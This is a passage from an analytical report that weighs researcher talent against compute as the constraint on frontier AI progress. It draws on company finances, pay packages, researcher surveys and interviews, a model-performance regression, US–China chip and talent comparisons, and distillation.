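Prices can also be misleading, because the argument depends on the cost of one more researcher or chip, and company accounts show only averages. Whitfill accepts two objections of this kind to his own work on OpenAI and its competitors. A company that grows very quickly has to pay for recruiting and training on top of salaries, so another researcher costs more than payroll figures indicate. A company that buys chips in bulk may get a discount, in which case another chip costs less than average. Ignoring either effect would make labour's contribution look too small.

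A shortage of chips has the opposite effect. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity. That capacity costs $10–15 million per megawatt. An experiment therefore costs Anthropic more than the rent on the chips, because the same chips could have earned several times that rent from customers. If including this lost revenue doubled the cost of Anthropic's R&D compute in the third quarter of 2026, labour's share would fall from 22% to about 13%.

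Anthropic has also paid extra to get chips quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the loss to compute that Anthropic rented for short periods. Sacra reports that this compute was more expensive than usual and was the main reason Anthropic's adjusted profit margin fell. Anthropic also recorded about $2 billion of charges for matching donations that quarter, more than the loss itself, so the compute does not fully explain the loss. Still, a company that could easily wait for cheaper chips would not pay a premium for $5 billion of compute. Some of the urgency came from customers, so the spending is better evidence that compute was scarce than that the scarcity held back research.

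Anthropic could pay the premium because its revenue had grown so much. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) compares the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent in one quarter of 2026 with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies growing this fast are probably often short of one input or the other, and spending shares are least reliable during such shortages.

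### The pay race

Anthropic spent an average of $106,920 per employee per month on staff in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $1.3 million a year. That average covers all staff, including those in sales. Total staff costs imply about 5,300 employees, and Anthropic spent about $620,000 a month per employee on compute and infrastructure.

Much of the pay is probably in shares. Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves out share-based pay and charitable contributions. According to Sacra's figures, its adjusted and ordinary operating results differ by about $3.1 billion for the quarter. Subtracting the $2 billion for donations leaves roughly $1.1 billion for share-based pay and any other charitable contributions. Share-based pay depends on how investors value the company as well as on how much research its staff produce.

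Meta made the best-known attempt to buy talent. In mid-2025, after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers, it paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, a training-data supplier. It hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence group, then offered researchers at OpenAI, Google and other companies packages reportedly worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. One package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Kabir notes that its recipient left in September 2026, after just a year.

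Parekh lists Meta's later AI products, named Muse, with OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini among the competitors to Anthropic's coding tools. Meta's return to the competition is only limited evidence that talent had been holding it back, because Meta was also buying chips on a huge scale, and many of the people it hired knew how other companies built their models. Separating these effects would require knowing how much compute Meta's old and new teams each needed to reach the same capability.

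### Why abundant compute raises pay

High pay can result from a company having a lot of compute, so it is not conclusive evidence that talent is the scarcer input. Someone who makes a $5 billion annual research budget 1% more productive adds as much research as another $50 million of spending would, so the company gains by paying that person anything less than $50 million a year.

The same person would be worth only $1.4 million a year to MiniMax, whose R&D compute cost $141 million over the period that Denain and Wu studied. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's projected increase in R&D compute would have raised the value of a 1% improvement from $50 million to $90 million, even if the researcher had become no better and no harder to replace.

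By this reasoning, a small improvement could justify even Meta's billion-dollar package. If the package was spread over five years, it cost $200 million a year, which a 4% improvement to a $5 billion budget would repay, as would a 0.8% improvement to a $25 billion budget. Improvements of that size are believable when nine-tenths of R&D compute goes to work other than final training runs. If better judgement had let OpenAI skip a tenth of the $4.5 billion it spent on such work in 2024, it would have saved $450 million, nearly two-thirds of its salary bill.

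A researcher worth $50 million to one company and $1 million to everyone else can be hired for a little over $1 million. Pay approaches the researcher's full value only when several companies with huge compute budgets want the same person, which began to happen as more companies built large clusters.

A shortage of chips can therefore raise researchers' pay. When a company cannot buy another $50 million of compute at any reasonable price, a person who gets 1% more out of its existing chips is worth more than $50 million. High pay for the best researchers is compatible with compute being the main constraint, and might even result from it.

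Companies offer enormous sums to a few people, while their research staffs remain small compared with their compute budgets. This suggests that they value the quality of researchers much more than the number. A $100 million offer to one researcher therefore does not by itself show that adding a thousand competent researchers would speed up progress.

### Buying knowledge and buying time

Some of the money pays for what a researcher already knows. Denain and Wu point out that most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, so a competitor that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the cost. If a new employee's knowledge saves a company 5% of a $4.5 billion exploration budget, it is worth $225 million. That gain comes only once, and it fades as methods change. It also doesn't advance the frontier, because the previous employer had already made the discovery.

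In an analysis of how companies with less compute keep up, Epoch AI argues that a follower who instantly understood a new model would still need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leaders moved further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai could learn from published work and from using their competitors' models, yet both spent far more on other R&D compute than on final training runs. MiniMax's somewhat higher share for final runs fits the idea that followers can skip some experiments, but Z.ai's share, which is close to OpenAI's, does not.

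Companies also pay for speed. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model raises revenue by 5%, releasing it two weeks earlier is worth about $130 million. The person who makes that possible may be only slightly better than the next candidate. When customers switch quickly to the best model, small differences in skill produce large differences in revenue, so pay exaggerates how much researchers differ. It also exaggerates how much faster the field would advance if every company had better staff, since most of the extra revenue comes from releasing a model before competitors do.

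### Noam Shazeer's return to Google and his departure

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, left Google to found the chatbot company Character.AI. *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley* (Clark, Woo and colleagues, Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 for him to return and work on projects including Gemini. Less than two years later, according to the article, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

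MediaPost's *Google VP Engineering, Gemini Co-Lead Leaves For OpenAI* (2026) explains that the $2.7 billion paid for a licensing deal with Character.AI, not a salary. Google therefore received technology as well, but the price still shows how much a company with plenty of chips will pay for one person and what comes with him.

Shazeer's departure from Google may have benefited OpenAI partly by hurting Google, which in the same week also lost John Jumper, who led the work on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, to Anthropic (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). A company that gains from a rival's loss will pay more than a researcher's own output justifies, and the extra pay adds nothing to overall progress. But OpenAI probably wanted Shazeer's research more than it wanted to weaken Google, since it put him to work on methods for building models (Chang,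 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*).

Famous researchers can also be valuable as a signal to investors. *Who is the Orthodox Jewish AI genius* (Ben-David, 2026) links Shazeer's exit to a £180 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company, more than sixty times what Google had paid to get him back. If keeping him would have prevented even a small part of that fall, a huge retention package would have been cheap for shareholders, whatever he discovered. But share prices move for many reasons, and investors may have reacted to what the departure suggested about Google's plans rather than to the loss of his work.

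A company with some of the world's largest data centres still had to choose between two projects, and it cut compute for one to supply the other. Managers usually allocate chips to teams directly rather than selling them, so a team can be very short of compute without the shortage appearing in the company's accounts. Clark and colleagues do not establish that the cut caused Shazeer to leave, and he may have had other reasons.

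If researchers do choose employers partly for their chips, access to compute is part of the job offer. Clark and colleagues report that venture capital firms now advertise access to AI chips to attract startups. A company with little compute would have to offer more money to hire the same person, and an outsider who saw only the salary would mistake the company's shortage of compute for a shortage of talent.

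## What AI researchers say limits their work

Outsiders can only infer from a company's accounts what it was short of, but several groups have asked researchers directly what limits their work. In a broad survey of the field, most respondents ranked talent as the main limit, but people who had worked at leading AI companies were more likely to mention compute.

### The CSET survey

In June 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) surveyed AI researchers in the United States. CSET published a report in 2023, and *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) presented the results at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

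The team collected email addresses for 27,172 people who published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Industry researchers publish less, so the team added 3,894 people whose LinkedIn profiles showed an AI engineering job or a technical role at an AI startup. It received 410 complete replies and 123 partial ones. The AAAI paper gives no response rate, but if the team wrote to every address, about 1.7% replied. Nobody knows how the others would have answered. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online archive of the survey materials, mentions 47 further replies gathered through personal networks. Including them would not change the main results.

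Respondents each considered the project from the past five years that had contributed most to their field. Some 90% rated "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" as very or extremely important to its success, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. Respondents could rate every factor as important, but they also had to choose what they would do first if the budget of their current project doubled. Hiring researchers, programmers or engineers was the first choice of 52%, while about a fifth would first buy compute and a similar share would first collect or clean data.

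Respondents had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. However, 76% had revised projects at least sometimes over the previous two years because they lacked compute.

### Academia and industry

Academics reported spending much less than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but using about the same number of GPU-hours (an hour's use of one chip). Many used university machines that were already paid for, which may also explain why few wanted to spend a doubled budget on chips. An hour on an old chip counts the same as an hour on a new one, so projects with equal GPU-hours can differ greatly in the computing power they used.

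Academics were more likely to say that their need for compute had outgrown their access to it over the past two years, but they were not significantly more worried about the future. Of the academics asked about moving to industry, 35% cited better computing resources as a significant factor and 70% cited better pay, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *The AI innovation race*, a law firm's summary of the CSET report.

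In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), two members of the team say they think this lack of concern arises because academics with little compute have already settled into subfields that don't need much. One respondent wrote, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This makes the answers about abandoned projects hard to interpret, because the 43% of respondents who said they had never rejected a project for lack of compute may never have considered one that required a large training run.

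### Why the survey cannot settle the question for frontier developers

Two-thirds of the people who completed the survey worked in academia. Only 120 worked in industry, and the AAAI paper does not separate frontier developers from other companies. The highest answer respondents could give for their biggest project was "more than 500,000" GPU-hours. Meta's 16,384-chip cluster for Llama 3 used 500,000 GPU-hours in about 31 hours.

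The survey also took place five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Frontier training runs became more than a hundred times larger over the next three years, based on Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold annual growth.

Most published research uses very little compute. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, studied 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs and had five authors. Only about a sixth of papers stated how many GPUs they used, and when Hao and colleagues asked authors, 46% had used more than their paper reported. Even so, a typical project was very small by industry standards. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time,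 and 85% had no budget for cloud computing.

In the CSET survey, the researchers who used more compute, and so came closest to frontier work, were more worried about getting enough of it and more often made it their top budget priority. Heavy users in academia were the most worried. Heavier users may worry more because compute becomes scarcer as projects grow, or because people who believe in large experiments choose to run them. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains progress on large general-purpose models, but argue that this affects only a small minority of researchers. Micah Musser, lead author of the 2023 report, calls language models "important but anomalous" in The Hill's *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*. Treating them as an exception is reasonable when setting policy for the whole field, but forecasts of frontier AI depend on these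 models.

The respondents credited talent for their own success but gave compute the most credit for AI progress as a whole. The table shows how many strongly agreed that each factor had driven progress over the past decade or would drive it over the next.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
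| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

Only the changes for compute and algorithms were statistically significant. CSET, as quoted by Gilbert + Tobin, warns that the predicted shift towards algorithms may reflect researchers' own interests, since they tend to find progress that needs their creativity more interesting than progress through computing power alone.

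An input can be important without being scarce. Nearly every project needs skilled people, so we should expect a 90% rating for talent whether or not one more researcher would help. The question about doubled budgets is a better test of scarcity because it concerns additional money, but the answers depend on what respondents think someone can usefully give them. When CSET asked which resources the government should provide, 268 people chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Grant money, which can pay for either, was the most popular choice.

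### Forethought's interviews

Researchers at leading companies were more concerned about compute. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of such companies. The interviewers found all five through their own professional networks and think the answers best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress.

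The interviewers described a company that replaces each employee with 30 equally skilled digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. It has enough extra compute to run the copies, while its compute for experiments and training keeps growing at the usual rate. The researchers first considered how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, then estimated how quickly the company would make 3, 10 and 30 years of normal progress.

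Most of the researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said it already was, because their company had a backlog of jobs waiting for chips. But the researchers also thought the copies could learn more from the same compute by designing experiments better, watching them constantly and stopping the bad ones early.

The researchers disagreed about how much this would help. One argued that people are already good at choosing experiments and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could be. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value and that the copies might find more of them. A third expected large savings from eliminating subtle bugs, including experiments that answer the wrong question.

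The gains would probably be largest in small experiments, which often take longer to code than to run. Large runs lose less time to bugs because teams usually test the code at small scale first. But small experiments can't always replace large ones. One researcher suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4, might not have improved GPT-2.

Some work needs little compute. One researcher described fine-tuning as limited more by talent than by compute, so abundant labour could produce many more specialised models. The extra workers could also write high-quality training data. In robotics, however, progress would have to wait for data from the physical world, no matter how many researchers a company had.

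The five researchers guessed that overall AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times faster, and stressed how unsure they were. If we treat these guesses as multiples of research effort and weight labour and compute equally, a 2-fold gain implies a σ of about 0.5, and a 20-fold gain implies about 0.93. That range includes most of the values in dispute in the debate over whether compute would stop a software-driven acceleration. The implied values may be too low. Training compute grows no faster than usual in the scenario, so algorithmic research would have to speed up more than overall progress.

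### Later interviews

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The 25 included seven researchers at frontier companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching published papers and workshops, and others through recommendations and professional contacts.

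Compute came up as a possible limit on automated AI research in 11 interviews, and data in 5. These counts don't measure how much interviewees thought each constraint mattered. Some saw the limits on compute as engineering problems that companies could overcome, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

A researcher at a frontier company called human time a "massive binding constraint" that would disappear once models could evaluate their own work. Fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which is part of research taste. If they are right, talent could remain scarce even after AI systems do most of the programming.

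When Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models that could do AI research, participants in ten interviews described a trade-off between using scarce chips for internal research and using them to serve customers. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute running such a model might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, companies would have good reason to move chips from customers to research, which could make compute scarcer even as research labour became cheap.

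Both sets of interviews were mostly about a future in which AI does the research, so they don't measure what limits researchers today. People who expect labour to become abundant will naturally look for the next shortage. Someone could consistently believe that talent is the main constraint now and that compute will be later.

Surveys of how much AI tools help staff don't measure whether research as a whole speeds up. Cunningham and colleagues cite self-reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about fourfold at Anthropic, but a researcher who writes code four times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for chips.

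### A better question

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking managers what progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. This avoids some of these problems because managers would give all three answers in the same unit and would judge the effect of a specific change instead of how important an input is in general.

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on researchers and $5 billion on research compute. A manager expects 10% more progress from doubling the researchers and 50% more from doubling the compute. Doubling compute has five times the effect but also costs five times as much, so an extra billion dollars buys the same gain whichever input it is spent on. Per dollar, neither input limits progress more than the other.

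The manager's answer about doubling both researchers and compute shows whether the two are complements or substitutes. Here the separate gains multiply to exactly the combined gain (1.10 × 1.50 = 1.65), which implies a σ of 1 in the standard formula. An expected gain above 65% would make the inputs complements, because each would be more useful with more of the other, and a gain below 65% would make them substitutes.

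Managers' guesses about the effect of doubling an input are too rough to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, and few have seen the tenfold changes that would make the differences clear. The survey would therefore be more useful for showing which input matters more now.

The wording would have to specify whether the new researchers are as good as the present ones, and whether the extra compute is for experiments or for the final training run. It should also specify a time period, because new staff may slow a team down for a month but speed it up over a year. Managers who compete for chips might exaggerate how much they need them, but a company could compare their predictions with what happened when teams did get more people or compute.

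## What differences between companies and countries show

Developers differ in how much compute and talent they have, so comparing their models is another way to find out which matters more. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson made the largest such comparison in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and estimate that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same score.

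### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues collected data on 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They recorded each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of hard multiple-choice questions in many subjects, and calculated its training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

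Here y is the score as a fraction and C is training compute in FLOP. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which accounts for extra points being harder to gain near 100%. The period effect captures methods that the whole field adopted. The developer effect captures how much better or worse a company's models do than those of a small developer with the same compute. The model effect is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

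Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by 0.789 converts it to tenfold increases in compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.407 is equivalent to 1.78 tenfold increases, or about 60 times the compute. DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 is equivalent to 2.3 times the compute. Between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024, improvements in shared methods had the same effect as 7.5 times the compute.

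Some of these estimates are very imprecise. OpenAI's effect is estimated at a factor of about 10, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to more than 500, so the regression can't show whether OpenAI uses compute better than a small developer does.

### How much compute explains at the frontier

The 80–90% figure comes from the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute's share of the score is 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the baseline amount of compute. Both are consistent with a baseline of about 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 chip can perform in under an hour. A baseline of 10^22 FLOP would give 52% and 81%.

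The change from one model to the other is more informative because it does not depend on the starting point. The log-odds rose by 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3. On these figures, compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is probably far too high. Mertens and colleagues put it at 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, using a website's estimates of the model's size and data. Epoch AI assumed that the training run used at most 100,000 H100s for 165 days. Even at their full 16-bit speed, those chips would have performed only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the true figure was a tenth of Mertens and colleagues' figure, compute added 2.1 instead of 2.9, which is still most of the improvement.

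Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without that website's figures, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model. But they put V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about 16 times what Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. They seem to have counted all 671 billion of V3's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion for each token. The error makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is, so the factor of 2.3 is not good evidence about the company's skill.

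The result also depends on including small models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, ten times the compute adds only 0.467 to the log-odds, and shared methods improved by a factor of about 50 instead of 7.5. With these estimates, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. The data leave out reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, and Mertens and colleagues found that frontier progress depends less on scale when they included such models. Compute was probably still the largest factor in this period, but its share could easily have been well below 80%.

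### Why developer effects do not measure talent

The developer effects are not a reliable measure of each company's talent, because a single company's models differ widely even though its staff is much the same from one model to the next. Among the major developers' models, after allowing for compute, date and developer, one at the 90th percentile uses compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a harder mathematics benchmark, the factor is 186. Differences in purpose probably explain much of this variation, since a model built for programming may do badly on general knowledge.

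The most efficient models were also built using larger ones. Microsoft trained its small Phi models partly on text generated by OpenAI's models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the smallest model from a major developer to pass a score of 15%, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained to imitate the original. The regression counts the compute for the last step but not for the larger model.

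Part of what looks like a developer's special skill may also come from having more chips for experiments.

Talent also affects the compute term. In the earlier example of a 90-day run, engineers who get 1.66 times as much useful work from the same chips can train on 1.66 times as many tokens, and the regression counts the whole improvement as compute. Good researchers also help a company raise money for chips. The period effect comes from the work of researchers across the field, although it cannot explain why one company is ahead of another.

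The regression is therefore evidence that compute is the binding constraint in the sense that differences in compute explain much of the ranking at the frontier. It provides little evidence about how much another researcher would add.

### Counting researchers

Comparing the United States and China provides a different test, because China has plenty of researchers but far fewer chips. The size of the imbalance depends on what one counts.

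In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang count authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them with the help of AI tools. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports their finding that the share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share working in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%.

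The 2022 figures come from a much smaller sample. But even a sample of 500 would have a standard error of only about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain a shift of this size. One cause is that more Chinese researchers stay at home. Of those with a first degree from China, 69% now work there, up from 57%. China still loses more researchers than it attracts, and the United States still gains.

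However, a conference count is a poor guide to frontier talent. A student who ran one experiment counts as much as the head of a laboratory, and companies that keep their methods secret have few authors in the count. If Carnegie's share holds for all the authors, about 10,400 of them work in China. Yet a headhunter quoted by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* thinks only about 200 people in the country could lead a large pretraining run.

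Broader counts rank countries differently, and both rankings can be right because they cover different people. Stanford's AI Index, according to Fortune (2026), found that the United States has by far the most AI researchers and developers of any country, although the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017.

### Counting chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate combines customs records with chips made in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) added up known computing clusters and found 75% in the United States and 15% in China, but its database covered only 10–20% of the world total.

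A chip's location does not show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates from indictments and press investigations that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about 3% of the world total and a third of the compute in China.

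Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which is generally legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI compute. If the legally owned chips are about 5% of the world total and provide the rest, Chinese companies use about a tenth of the world's AI compute.

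| Measure | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | 75% | 15% | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* |
| AI chips by owner, end of 2025, without smuggling | not given | just over 5% | Epoch AI |
| NeurIPS authors by workplace, 2022 | 46.4% | 27.1% | The Information |
| NeurIPS authors by workplace, 2025 | 34.2% | 40.6% | The Information |
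| NeurIPS authors by country of first degree, 2025 | 13% | 57% | Carnegie Endowment |

On the 72% and 10% figures, the United States has between eight and nine times as much AI compute per NeurIPS author as China. Even a difference this large is a poor way to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, because σ has little effect on the predicted ratio of the two countries' research effort. If research effort follows the CES formula with equal weights, and each country's inputs are its shares of the world total, American effort is 2.9 times China's at σ = 0.5, 2.5 times at σ = 1 and 2.3 times at σ = 2. Nobody can measure national research effort accurately enough to tell these ratios apart.

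### How far behind Chinese models are

China's best AI models trail American ones, though China would be level or ahead by now if the number of top researchers decided the race. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind.

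Some estimates are shorter. In a report on Moonshot's Kimi K3, the German broadcaster DW puts the lag at a few months. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, but not all of them, and some leading Chinese models are closed.

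The estimated gap also depends on how it is measured. New models come out only every few weeks or months, and two rarely have exactly the same score. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare a trailing model with the next frontier model above it, with the next one below it, or with a smooth line through the scores. A single release can also change the estimate. In November 2026, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the record on Epoch AI's index from 169 to 174.

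Percentage gaps are even less informative. The Next Web (2026) reports Stanford's finding that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has "collapsed to 2.7%". The figure compares ratings of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Only the difference in points between two Arena ratings is meaningful, and a 39-point difference implies that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The earlier gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points come from other benchmarks, so comparing them with the 2.7% doesn't show how much the gap has narrowed.

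### How much compute the lag is worth

A lag in months can be converted into a shortage of effective compute. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g, then

shortage = (5 × g)^(months behind / 12)

Suppose a Chinese developer trains with a tenth of the leaders' compute, roughly the gap that Epoch AI describes in an April 2026 essay on developers with less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's o1. The table shows how long a lag a tenfold gap would cause if both sides had equally good methods, and how large a compute shortage the actual seven-month lag implies.

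| Algorithmic gain per year | Expected lag from ten times less compute | Shortage implied by a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 10 months | 4.9× |
| 6× | 8 months | 7.3× |
| 10× | 7 months | 9.8× |

At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress, Chinese developers have made up for a factor of about two of the tenfold compute gap. At the fastest, they have made up for almost none of it, and their shortage of compute explains the whole lag. The estimate is rough, and the actual gap may be smaller than tenfold, particularly for ByteDance and Alibaba, which are much larger than MiniMax. Grunewald reports that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China, according to financing documents that Moonshot disputes. If Chinese developers have more chips than is publicly known, skill explains less of their catching up.

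The trend over time is harder to explain by compute alone. Chinese companies' share of the world's legally owned AI chips has fallen, but their lag has not clearly grown. Smuggled and rented chips may have made up for the decline. Better methods and help from American models are other possible explanations.

### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company that made up for scarce chips with skill, including the careful engineering behind its 8-bit training. Johnston and Zegart studied the 223 researchers credited on its first five papers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025). They rejected the claim that the company succeeded with inexperienced staff, because the 31 members of its core team averaged more than 1,500 citations each.

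Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 authors of seven papers. Of the 271 whose careers they could trace, 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions, including ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers. China can therefore train frontier researchers without sending them abroad.

American training still matters. The 80 authors who had been at an American institution are the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China. But citations are an imperfect measure of the skill that produced DeepSeek's models, because the models' success also adds citations. The median for all the authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's recent work.

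DeepSeek also pays less than its American competitors. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers there earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, compared with about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. Even after allowing for the cost of living, the American companies pay about twice as much, which helps them attract the best researchers. They also have more chips, so comparing the two countries' leading companies does not cleanly separate the effects of talent and compute.

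### How distillation works

Some of the efficiency of Chinese models comes from learning from stronger ones. In strict distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigns to every possible next token. A company using a competitor's model as a customer usually sees only the finished text, but it can still ask the model many questions, discard the bad answers, and train its own model on the rest.

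This saves compute because the teacher has already learned how to find good answers. If the student solves a task in 1% of attempts, it would need 100 attempts on average to find one correct solution to learn from, while a teacher that succeeds 80% of the time would need 1.25 attempts.

DeepSeek tried distillation with R1 as the teacher and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models as students. The 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 28.9%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the larger student 62.1% and the smaller one 33.8%.

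According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on that many tokens takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute used to train R1. But Alibaba had first pretrained that student on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, almost as much as R1. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed for post-training, but a follower still needs enough chips to pretrain a good student.

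### How much Chinese developers owe to it

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, far more than were needed to distil R1. International Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026) reports that US officials have warned that training on a competitor's outputs may sometimes break intellectual property rules. Nobody outside the companies knows how much worse their models would be without this data.

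The compute saved by distillation varies greatly with the benchmark. In the R1 experiment, the savings were several-fold on GPQA but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics benchmark. For broad abilities, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of that recipe, so it contributed at most a factor of six.

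These estimates weaken the case that Chinese developers are more skilled. If distillation saved them a factor of three, and they have made up for a factor of only two in total, then the rest of their methods must be somewhat less efficient than the leaders'. That would not be surprising, since the leaders have far more compute for experiments to improve their methods. The estimates are too rough to establish that Chinese methods are less efficient, but they make a large Chinese advantage in algorithms unlikely.

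Distillation also can't explain everything. A model that learns mainly from examples may do well on benchmarks that resemble those examples and worse elsewhere. Learning to reason in many different environments usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, and a Chinese developer still has to build those environments and make the training work. Its competitors could also refuse to sell access to their best models.

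A distilled model is misleading evidence about the roles of talent and compute. The follower's own training run needs little compute partly because another company already used compute to train the teacher model. Judging the follower's researchers by the low compute of that run credits them with gains that came from the other company's chips across the Pacific.

### Published methods

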